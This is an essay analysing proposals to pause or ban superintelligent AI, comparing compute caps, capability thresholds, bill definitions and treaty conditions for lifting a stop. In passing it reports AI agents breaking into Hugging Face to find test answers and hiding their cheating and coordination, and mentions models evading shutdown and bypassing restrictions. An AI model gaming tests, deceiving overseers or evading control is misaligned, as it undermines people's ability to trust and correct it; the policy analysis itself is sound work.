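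The reply also depends on where the line is. A limit low enough to rule out today's best general models would take away tools that doctors and scientists already use, and would prevent improvements that carry little danger. A line meant to prevent recursive self-improvement might also rule out one of the best defences against cyberattacks. Aguirre wants governments to fund AI that rewrites existing software so that its security can be proved mathematically. An AI able to do that for most of the world's software would have to be an excellent programmer, so it could also help build more capable AI.

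How much a stop would weaken defence depends on whether it also binds attackers. If everyone complied, neither defenders nor attackers would get better AI, and the main danger would come from models that already exist. If one state cheated, the others would face its more capable AI with weaker AI of their own. The loss of defensive AI is therefore a stronger objection to a stop that covers only some countries than to one that inspectors can enforce everywhere. Biological threats are a partial exception, because a dangerous virus can emerge naturally even if every government complies.

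### Delay and permanent loss

A person who dies during a ten-year delay in AI development loses as much as they would under a permanent ceiling on AI capability. Everyone else loses far more under the ceiling, because it removes any benefits that only AI beyond it could provide, whereas a delay postpones them.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares an immediate launch with never launching, and so estimates what people now alive would lose under a permanent ceiling. It assumes they can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. If the chance of disaster is p, launching is better when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. This result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If a successful launch extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, people should reject any risk above 33%. Many would also refuse to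 risk dying tomorrow for the chance of living centuries they can hardly imagine, and when Bostrom accounts for this reluctance, his models give more cautious results.

The total view tolerates very long delays, but it also weighs against a permanent ceiling. *Astronomical Waste* counts anything that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. If humanity needed superintelligence to spread beyond Earth, a permanent ceiling would be such a catastrophe. The two papers differ on decades of delay, but both give strong reasons against a permanent ceiling if the benefits above it are as great as Bostrom thinks. A defender of the ceiling has to argue that the benefits are smaller, that people can get most of them another way, or that superintelligence could never be safe enough. Some defenders would also argue that human control over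 the future, which none of these models measures, is worth more than longer lives.

A stop intended to be temporary can become permanent. Bostrom suggests that each time the launch date arrives, people may find the immediate danger too frightening and postpone the launch again. The decision-makers may also always be healthy enough to wait, because younger people replace those who grow old. Competition would make endless delay unlikely if several countries were free to go ahead, but a strict global agreement would remove that pressure.

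Even a small chance that a delay becomes permanent greatly increases the reduction in risk needed to justify it. Suppose a ten-year stop has a 10% chance of never ending, and people who never get the cure count as having lost the gamble, as in the break-even test. If the risk starts at 20%, the delay must then bring it below about 4%, instead of 13.7%. If the chance of permanence were 20%, even eliminating the risk would not be enough.

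## Where the line could be drawn

Where the line falls matters a great deal, because a stop that spared most medical and scientific tools would sacrifice much less than one that banned them. Developers must be able to apply the definition of what is banned before they train a model, and inspectors must be able to check compliance. The main candidates for the line are an amount of computing power, AI that matches human abilities, certain dangerous properties, and a legal definition of superintelligence.

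### Computing power

In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) called for an "indefinite hard limit" on the total computation used to train any one neural network, and another on how fast the network runs. He estimated that OpenAI had used about 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which could match many people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. He suggested that this amount of computation might separate human-competitive AI from superhuman AI.

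His later figures are higher. *How to not build AGI*, in *Keep the Future Human*, starts the training cap at 10²⁷ FLOP and the running cap at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and would require developers to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the running cap equals about 100,000 of these chips. At full speed, they would reach the training cap in about four months.

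*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its limit a thousand times lower. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that were already behind the frontier, used about four and five times the upper limit in training, respectively, and GPT-4 used about twenty times the limit. People could keep using such models but not train new ones on that scale.

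The two proposals differ so much because they have different purposes. Aguirre's cap was higher than any model had reached at the time, and he meant it as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He accepts that only a very low cap would prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society, and relies on other rules to prevent that. The draft agreement is meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, so it sets a cautiously low cap, even though this rules out some useful models.

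Training compute is easier to measure than anything else on the list. Chips can sign messages with a built-in secret key, and Aguirre proposes using such keys to measure how much work each chip does and check where it is. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that returns a signed message within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. The draft agreement relies at first on inspectors with physical access. It bans clusters larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

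Even so, someone has to decide how to count computation. Aguirre notes that a chip's speed can vary tenfold with the precision of its arithmetic. Developers can also save most of the computation by training an existing model further or using it to teach a new one. Suppose a small company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and adds another 2 × 10²³. Each run is below the draft agreement's upper limit, but together they exceed it. Aguirre's later version counts all the computation that goes into a model's output, which closes this gap in principle, but inspectors would have to trace where every model came from.

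A more serious problem is that a fixed cap permits more capable AI every year. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as the draft agreement assumes, then after three years a run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that needed 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when the limit began. After a little over four years the factor would reach 100. Developers could then use runs too small to need approval, which sixteen H100s in an office could finish in two weeks, to produce models that the agreement had originally banned.

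Aguirre cites a slower rate of improvement, 2.5 times a year, measured on image recognition. That still compounds to a factor of about 16 over three years, and he admits that a cap would not be useful for very long if the most capable models improved as quickly.

Governments could respond to more efficient training by cutting the cap by two-thirds every year, but they would soon have to inspect ordinary computers. The draft agreement would instead restrict the research that makes training more efficient. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list. The proposal concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It also requires the kind of central control over science that Polanyi objected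 to and that a simple ceiling on capability had seemed to avoid.

The average rate also hides sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. A comparable discovery during a stop could make the cap useless before anyone noticed. Methods that let a finished model reason for longer could do the same, because they add capability without much more training. Aguirre's cap on running models partly addresses this, but the draft agreement mainly limits training. It describes the growth of such methods as an early sign that its approach may stop working.

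### Human level

Some people would let development continue until AI reaches human level and stop there. The reasons Dickens gives are that AI may not be catastrophically dangerous until after that point and that human-level AI could help with safety research. Bostrom relies on similar reasoning when he advises building such a system quickly and then pausing before deploying it.

To establish that an AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people, a regulator would need a list of jobs, a test for each one and a rule about how many passes are enough. Some researchers use a single score instead. In *Superintelligence*, a 2025 debate published by The Cognitive Revolution, the MIT professor Max Tegmark cited a definition of AGI that he had developed with others. By that definition, GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%. Tegmark named long-term memory as one area where the best systems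 were still very poor.

An average score across many abilities works badly as a stopping point. If the score gave ten abilities equal weight, a model with no long-term memory would score at most 90%, however far it surpassed people at the other nine. Its developer could stay below the line for years by leaving that weakness alone, even if the model could already do most of the harm that the line was meant to prevent.

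Dickens opposes waiting for human level because stopping there would be harder than stopping now, and gives four reasons:

1. Human-level AI would be enormously valuable, so companies and their lobbyists would resist a pause more strongly.
2. AI that could speed up safety research could also speed up capabilities research, and probably by more, because AI tends to be best at tasks whose results are easy to measure. If one person in a garage could do work that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would also find secret research harder to catch.
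3. A developer that had kept its lead in order to spend it on safety at the last minute would have to give up its profits at the moment when its judgement was least reliable.
4. Cheap labour that anyone could copy would change society so much that a plan made beforehand might no longer work.

Dickens' third reason applies mainly to a company that stops alone, while the others also apply to a treaty. A commenter adds that selling shares to the public could make it harder for a company to pause.

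Dickens also gives the counterargument that public anger could outweigh the economic pressure to continue, because people already dislike AI and would dislike it far more if it took their jobs. Dickens hopes this is true but does not think it is a reason to wait. People who lose their jobs to AI might demand a share of its profits rather than a halt, and stopping would then be more expensive for a government that had come to depend on those profits to support them. Dickens also suspects that by the time governments are ready to act, stopping "as soon as possible" may mean stopping at human level anyway, in which case the two plans would differ less than they seem to.

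The plan to use human-level AI to solve the safety problem also has weaknesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that early human-level systems may not be good enough to make superintelligence safe quickly, and that building better ones increases the danger. Researchers would also need either a system that shared their aims or a way to get honest work out of one that didn't. Once an AI can do AI research, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires much more intrusive inspection. These are good reasons not to rely on the plan, but they do not show that it would fail. Researchers would probably learn things from a human-level system they could not learn from today's models.

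Human level is also arguably the wrong threshold. Chess programs beat the best players through faster search, long before they could match human intuition about the game. Similarly, an AI may become dangerous through a few superhuman skills, such as breaking into computers, copying itself and persuading people to help, while it remains worse than people at many other things. A system that matches people is not necessarily dangerous, since one more average worker would not be a threat. A million cheap copies of a skilled researcher might be, but the danger would depend on their speed and cost, which a test of human level would not measure.

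OpenAI's agents did not need to match people at everything to carry out their July break-in. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to their test, and that they tried to hide their cheating and coordination. A government worried about such attacks would do better to test for hacking and deception directly than to wait for a general score to reach 100%.

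### Dangerous properties

*Keep the Future Human* argues that AI systems are most dangerous when they combine high autonomy, great generality and very high intelligence. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous but too weak to do much damage. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a highly intelligent system that only answers questions doesn't act on its own.

Aguirre would discourage the combination through liability before banning it outright. Anyone who built or ran such a system would be liable for the harm it did, and victims would not have to prove fault. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases. Developers could return to ordinary liability by making a safety case, a documented argument that their system lacks one of the three properties or is safe enough to control. A judge could also halt work that endangered the public.

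Liability would partly correct the incentives of a company that takes all the profit from AI but bears only some of the harm. However, no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and after human extinction there would be no one to bring a lawsuit. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing harm on that scale. He wants it in place while governments build a licensing system, which would eventually require developers to provide numerical guarantees of safety before building the most capable models.

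The three properties track the danger better than total FLOP does, but none has an agreed cut-off, and autonomy is easy to add. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent when somebody writes a program that feeds its answers back to it as instructions and gives it access to tools. *Close the Gates* itself mentions that developers can turn language models into agents this way. If a company released a passive model's weights, anyone who downloaded them could add autonomy.

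In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre suggests that developers link limited systems into a more powerful one, which raises another hard case. An inspector who examined each component would find nothing forbidden, so the decision to allow the combined system would depend on how well people controlled it. Aguirre wants any autonomous part to come with a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers can provide such figures for aircraft parts, but mostly can't yet for large neural networks, whose workings they barely understand.

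Besides the three danger points that Gardels recorded (self-improvement, autonomy and self-chosen goals), Eric Schmidt described other steps on the "capability ladder". He expected the first signs of "real AGI" when a system could correct and learn from its own errors, for example while writing software, and he expected AI to later discover and prove new scientific results by itself. AI has since proved major theorems, and development has continued. Schmidt's ladder does not show at which step development should stop, so it is more useful as a series of warnings than as a line.

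Schmidt was particularly worried about autonomous systems with access to email, large amounts of money, specialised laboratories or weapons. Banks and laboratories could restrict that access without measuring how intelligent a system is. But this would regulate the use of AI rather than its development, and it would not help against a system able to break in.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement attracts support as a stopping point because it could take AI past every other line before anyone reacted. In November, Representative Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at self-improvement and hoped some Republicans would vote for it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar called for the ban a day after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published new evidence of acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's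 models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research.

A strict definition would cover only AI research with no human involvement, so AI could still speed up research greatly without crossing the line. Suppose AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast, and if it does 90%, ten times as fast. A company could therefore compress a decade of progress into a year with people still doing a tenth of the work. It could also satisfy the rule on paper by having an employee approve whatever the AI proposed.

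A loose definition would cover any AI that speeds up AI research, including the coding assistants programmers use every day. A regulator could choose a middle course and forbid research that AI speeds up more than, say, threefold. But it would have to estimate how fast the same research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data even to make its estimate. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach, because researchers can improve algorithms without launching a product or starting an unusually large training run.

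### Definitions in law

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines several of these lines and bases its pause on training compute. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new federal department would adjust each year. GPT-4, now more than three years old, would qualify. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that had not yet been released.

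The sponsors of the permanent ban changed its definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This could have covered chatbots already on sale, since Aguirre had written two years earlier that systems such as GPT-4 matched typical people across a wide variety of tasks. In the bill they introduced on 23 September, the AI had to exceed human performance across "most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity.

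The new wording is narrower but still hard to apply. It does not settle whether an AI must exceed a typical person, an expert or the best person in each field. "Most" also depends on how a regulator divides up human knowledge. Suppose an AI is better than people in five of ten domains, including mathematics, which is not most of them. If the regulator counts algebra, geometry and analysis separately, the AI is better in seven of twelve, and the same system becomes illegal.

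The part about disempowering humanity is much closer to the danger people fear, but nobody can safely test directly whether a system falls under it. Regulators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests of planning, hacking and deception. Experts who disagree about the danger of AI would probably disagree about the inference too.

The bill also bans AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* mentions recursive self-improvement, evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Reason quotes the first as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside a company.

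Reason objects that the ban would cover AI that the leading companies already use. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who warn in a press release (reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*) that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both traits are on the list. Reason grants that people could argue about whether a doubling of speed "greatly" accelerates research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

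The sponsors could reply that this is the point of the bill. Casar says in the same press release that it would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so developers might be able to keep an altered version of a model. Removal might work for the ability to evade shutdown. It's much harder to see how anyone could remove a model's ability to do AI research without making it worse at programming and mathematics, because AI research requires many of the same skills.

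If the bill is meant to stop models already in use, it is much stricter than its title suggests. Many people who would support a ban on superintelligence might not vote to ban their coding assistant. The vague wording also matters more because people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A researcher could face a criminal trial over the meaning of "greatly accelerate".

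Banning a system for any one of six traits also makes false alarms more likely. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless model fails at least one test is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. An earlier Senate bill, sponsored by the Republican Josh Hawley, combined its criteria instead. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill describes AI that can operate independently for long periods, think at or above the human level in most fields, and potentially rewrite itself to escape human control. If a system had to fail three tests of that kind, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about one in 8,000, but a dangerous system that lacked one of the traits would be missed. Hawley's bill would also only subject the systems it describes to evaluation.

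### Banning harms instead

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in his debate with Tegmark, published by The Cognitive Revolution, that any legal definition of superintelligence would also ban systems that people want. Ball imagined an AI that had largely solved mathematics, compressed a century of science into a decade, sped up AI research, and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous. He argued that in practice, a ban would mean legislators picking some future model, such as GPT-7, and declaring it too frightening to build.

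The mathematical part of Ball's example has arrived much sooner than that. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI published the solution in September 2026. In October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of computation. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. AI has now solved several problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, though not every open problem in the field.

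These results support Ball in one respect. A law passed in 2025 against AI that surpassed the best mathematicians would have prevented them, and a proof about fluid flow threatens nobody. But a model that can settle famous conjectures may also be able to break codes that depend on hard mathematics. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they are withholding their methods.

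Ball's example also works better against some definitions than others. The 2025 statement on superintelligence concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system could solve most of mathematics and still fall well short of that, especially if it had a poor memory. The objection is stronger against the Sanders and Casar bill. Mathematics alone would not amount to "most domains", but Ball's system also accelerates AI research, which is enough for the bill to ban it.

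Tegmark replied that a law could avoid defining superintelligence by stating which harms society will not accept and requiring companies to show independent experts that their systems are unlikely to cause them, as drug companies do. The requirements would be easy for low-risk software, such as a translation program, and demanding for the most powerful systems. Developers could not build a superintelligence because nobody could yet show that it would stay under control, but most other AI would go ahead.

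To show why the company should bear the burden of proof, Tegmark used thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against drugs that deform babies' limbs would have been useless, because nobody had foreseen that harm and the next drug might damage a different organ. Tegmark wrongly presented this as an American disaster. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market because its reviewer wanted better evidence of safety even before she knew about the birth defects, which strengthens Tegmark's case.

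Ball answered that companies cannot prove a negative. Aviation regulators check that parts such as turbine blades meet technical standards, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Engineers developed those standards through long experience. Nobody has that experience with superintelligence, and Ball thinks standards written without such experience tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. Tegmark responded that learning from accidents worked for cars and fire but would be reckless for a technology where one mistake could be fatal.

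Even if the rules define harms, a regulator must still decide which systems count as powerful enough for the strictest tests. Ball gave an example from the FDA of why such classifications matter. A company was able to sell genetically engineered mouth bacteria without consulting the agency because the law classed them as probiotics. AI developers would have a similar incentive to describe a new model as a minor update to an old one.

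The two men disagreed less than the title of the debate suggests. Ball said that if experts could express their worries as concrete tests, companies would probably run them without a law. He had already changed position once on such evidence. In 2024 he opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but said that a model able to reason deliberately would change the calculation. OpenAI released one that autumn, and he later supported a narrower bill. Ball can therefore accept a line based on a specific ability with a clear route to harm. Tegmark would also act on harms that nobody can yet describe, which make up most of what people fear from superintelligence.

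To serve as a stopping point, Tegmark's approach would also need to require approval for training and internal use. If developers need permission only to sell a model, they can still build and test it without permission, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

### How the lines compare

| Line | Clarity | Fit to the danger | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High, once the rules settle what counts | Loose, and looser every year | Hard for large runs today, easier as methods improve |
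| Human level | Low, because abilities are uneven | Loose, since a few skills may be enough to do harm | Easy, by leaving one ability weak |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Moderate, with no agreed cut-offs | Fairly close | Easy, because users can add autonomy |
| Recursive self-improvement | Low, because assistance shades into automation | Close for runaway progress, poor for misuse | Easy inside a company, with people approving the AI's work |
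| The US bill's definition and list of traits | Low for "most domains", better for some traits | Broad, and covers much useful AI | Harder, because one trait is enough |
| Unacceptable harms | Depends on the tests | Potentially the closest | Easier if a model can hide its abilities |

A limit on training compute is the clearest line to draw, but it tracks danger least well. Limits based on a system's properties or harms track it better, but they require judgements that developers can dispute. A combination is therefore more promising than any single limit. Regulators could use training compute to decide which systems to examine, then use tests of properties or harms to decide which of those may go ahead. A model might then exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and still pass. A much higher compute cap, such as Aguirre's, could remain as a backstop in case the tests failed.

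A combination would still let through a small model with dangerous abilities unless the threshold for examination fell as algorithms improved. The House bill's yearly adjustment could lower the threshold, but the official making the adjustment could also raise it under pressure from industry. A formula that lowered it automatically, unless the legislature voted otherwise, would be harder to lobby against.

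The best line also depends on who has to enforce it. Aguirre would use crisp definitions for international prohibitions and leave AI with more grey areas to national institutions. States that distrust one another can count chips more easily than agree on whether a model is autonomous. A national regulator can enter a laboratory, demand documents and hear both sides, so it can work with a vaguer definition. A treaty based on human-level ability or recursive self-improvement would need inspectors with similar powers inside the leading companies of every rival state, which may be harder to negotiate than a low cap on computing power.

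## Conditions for lifting a stop

A compute cap defines where developers must stop, but not what must change before they can resume. Unless someone sets those conditions in advance, a stop meant to last until AI is safe could last forever, or end as soon as a government loses patience.

The best-known conditions for lifting a stop are in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and Aguirre helped to found. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security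 adviser Susan Rice.

The signers disagree about whether their statement calls for a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The actor Stephen Fry thinks people could by definition neither understand nor control a superintelligence. If Fry is right, scientists could never honestly agree that it was safe, and the prohibition would be permanent.

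According to the debate transcript in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark told Ball that the vagueness was deliberate. He said that people first agreed there should be a law against child pornography, and experts worked out the definitions afterwards. That is a fair defence of a loose definition of superintelligence, but it works less well for the conditions for lifting a stop, because people who agree on stopping may disagree about when to resume. Tegmark says that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, was mainly worried about losing control of AI. Others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and some religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. A proof that people could control superintelligence would satisfy Mullen but not the others.

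### Scientific consensus

The statement does not name anyone to judge whether scientists agree. Many of the researchers who best understand the most capable models work for the companies that sell them, while independent researchers often lack access to those models. A survey of the whole field would avoid relying on either group alone, but somebody would still have to decide how much agreement was enough.

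*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Suppose a stop could be lifted once researchers reached a "consensus", defined as 90% of them putting that chance below 10%. Only 62% did in 2023. If a simple majority were enough, the condition would already have been met, before anyone knew how to control a superintelligence.

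A small change of wording would also make the condition easier to meet. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which many of the same people support, calls for consensus that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, while the 2025 statement says "will". Scientists could agree on "can" if they had one reliable method. They could agree on "will" only if they were also confident that developers would use the method, including a developer that had fallen behind and was in a hurry, and AI researchers have no special expertise in predicting what developers will do.

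Tegmark suggests a more definite standard, modelled on nuclear power. As he describes the US rules, a company must calculate that a reactor's risk of meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. A developer of superintelligence would make a similar calculation, and independent experts would check it. Nobody has a reliable way to make this calculation. Tegmark and three students tried it for a popular proposal in which people use AI systems to help them supervise more capable ones. In their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92% of the time. This result comes from a single model of one method, but under Tegmark's standard, a developer with nothing better to offer would not get permission.

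Experts could also agree and be wrong. They might share a mistaken assumption, or a government that wanted to resume might leave the strongest doubters off the panel. A numerical standard doesn't prevent either problem, but it makes both harder to hide because outsiders can check the calculation.

### Public support

Scientists can estimate a risk, but they have no authority to accept it for everyone else. Expert agreement therefore cannot satisfy the argument that people must consent to the risk, but requiring public support before lifting a stop can.

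Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults, Bryson Gillette Insights' *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and a similar share, 34%, would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16% were content for companies to continue as they do now or go faster. The pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous.

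These figures suggest that if scientists showed superintelligence was safe and the whole 34% accepted the finding, 50% of adults would support lifting the stop. Winning over everyone in the ambiguous group as well would raise support to 66%. If "strong" support means more than two thirds, the condition can't be met unless some people who said "never" change their minds.

They might, because opinions on a technology that doesn't exist yet are probably not very firm. The pollsters had told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics feared extreme risks, and people took both seriously. In the poll, 67% said that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Advocates can also make such results sound more decisive than they are. Tegmark says that 95% of Americans don't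 want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone except the 5% who, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), want it as quickly as possible, so it includes about 11% who would leave development to normal business.

A government or company could use the same softness to lift a stop too early. In a poll of 1,004 likely US voters published with the 2026 declaration, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until "proven safe". A pollster who told people that scientists had proved it safe might find strong support even if that were false. A referendum or a vote in a legislature would at least give opponents time to answer. Neither would settle which public has to agree, since a superintelligence built in California could endanger people in Nigeria, who have no vote there.

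Ball fears the opposite error, in which the public keeps blocking safe AI. He imagines the nine justices of the US Supreme Court voting on whether a future model, GPT-7, would take over the world, and expects all nine to say no. A panel of trade unions and other interested groups might still block the model because it would replace workers. This would be a serious fault in a stop meant only to prevent catastrophe. But some people signed the statement because they feared for workers, and to them, blocking the model for that reason would be a proper use of the condition.

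### Four tests for a condition

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares the conditions that governments could write into a treaty. Finke supposes that China and the members of NATO have capped the computing power developers may use to train a model, and will raise the cap in steps. They can't switch off one another's chips, so a state that breaks the agreement mainly risks its reputation.

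A good condition for lifting a stop should be accurate, so that states can meet it only when the danger has fallen. Companies with money at stake will try to meet it without reducing the danger, and people who want to keep the limit may try to stop anyone from meeting it. Every state should be able to verify whether the others have met the condition. It should also preserve sovereignty by leaving each state some way out if it changes its mind, since a state without one may refuse to join or may cheat. States will trust the condition more if a successful treaty has used a similar one.

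Accuracy and verifiability often conflict. A fixed end date, such as 1 January 2032, is perfectly verifiable but unrelated to safety, while "until AI is safe" describes the actual goal but gives inspectors nothing to check. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking is based on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less fearful governments would care more about being able to withdraw.

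| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
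| A condition that states specify later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgements, and some look generous. A period without incidents gets "medium" for accuracy, although Finke doubts that safe behaviour under a limit shows that AI would be safe without one. Even if the limit made no difference, a few years without incidents would prove little. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% every year, there would still be a 59% chance of five years without one. The condition is also easy to sabotage, because anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors.

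If a stop ended on a fixed date, companies could spend the last year buying chips and preparing enormous training runs for that day. A stop could instead last until a global project is set up, but such a project is hard to set up. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the stop in force by staying out.

Progress in preparedness covers research that makes AI safer and society's ability to cope with AI. This condition gets the highest grade for accuracy, but someone must first decide what counts as progress. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. States might reject the estimate because they were more or less cautious than the council, or because they cared more about unemployment. The council could instead judge solutions to a list of specific problems,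 like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Mathematicians have stated exactly what would count as a solution to each of those, but nobody has done the same for AI safety.

Finke describes an experiment that shows how developers could appear to meet a condition without actually meeting it. Researchers paid people to look for an input that would make a protected AI system give harmful answers to all ten test questions. After about 3,000 hours, nobody had found one. When the researchers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had accepted the first result, governments would have relaxed the limit less than a week before learning that the safeguard didn't work.

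A treaty could also make relaxing the stop conditional on each state submitting a plan for coping with advanced AI. Any state could then delay the relaxation for everyone by not submitting its plan. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a discouraging precedent. Its 194 parties were due to report new emissions targets in February 2025, but only 57 had done so by September.

### How treaties end

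Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none sets criteria for ending once it has achieved its goal. Their terms for ending mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early. Two of the agreements limited military technology that states had not yet built, as a limit on AI would.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage and guns of warships for the US, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan, and halted most of their battleship construction for ten years. It was to last until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, without having to give a reason. Several parties broke its letter or spirit. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later. Its end did not depend on whether naval competition had become less dangerous, and within five years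 Japan and the US were at war.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, it limited the US and the Soviet Union to one site each with 100 missile interceptors. Either could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". ASIL's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, written before the US left, points out that each party seems to have been free to judge this for itself. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing possible attacks by terrorists and hostile states and the changes since the Soviet collapse a decade earlier. The US left the following June.

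The two treaties show how easily a state can leave an agreement for reasons unrelated to its purpose. They are weaker evidence that a condition based on safety would fail, since neither treaty had one. The lack of precedent may also be due to the subject of the treaties, because governments never expected to find a safe way for every country to have nuclear weapons, so a treaty against their spread has no natural end. But many people who want to stop AI expect researchers to make it safe eventually.

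Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty with no exit clause can still end it at any time if they all consent. A single state generally can't withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it, but it may argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this might happen if a country outside the agreement came close to building more advanced AI than its members had.

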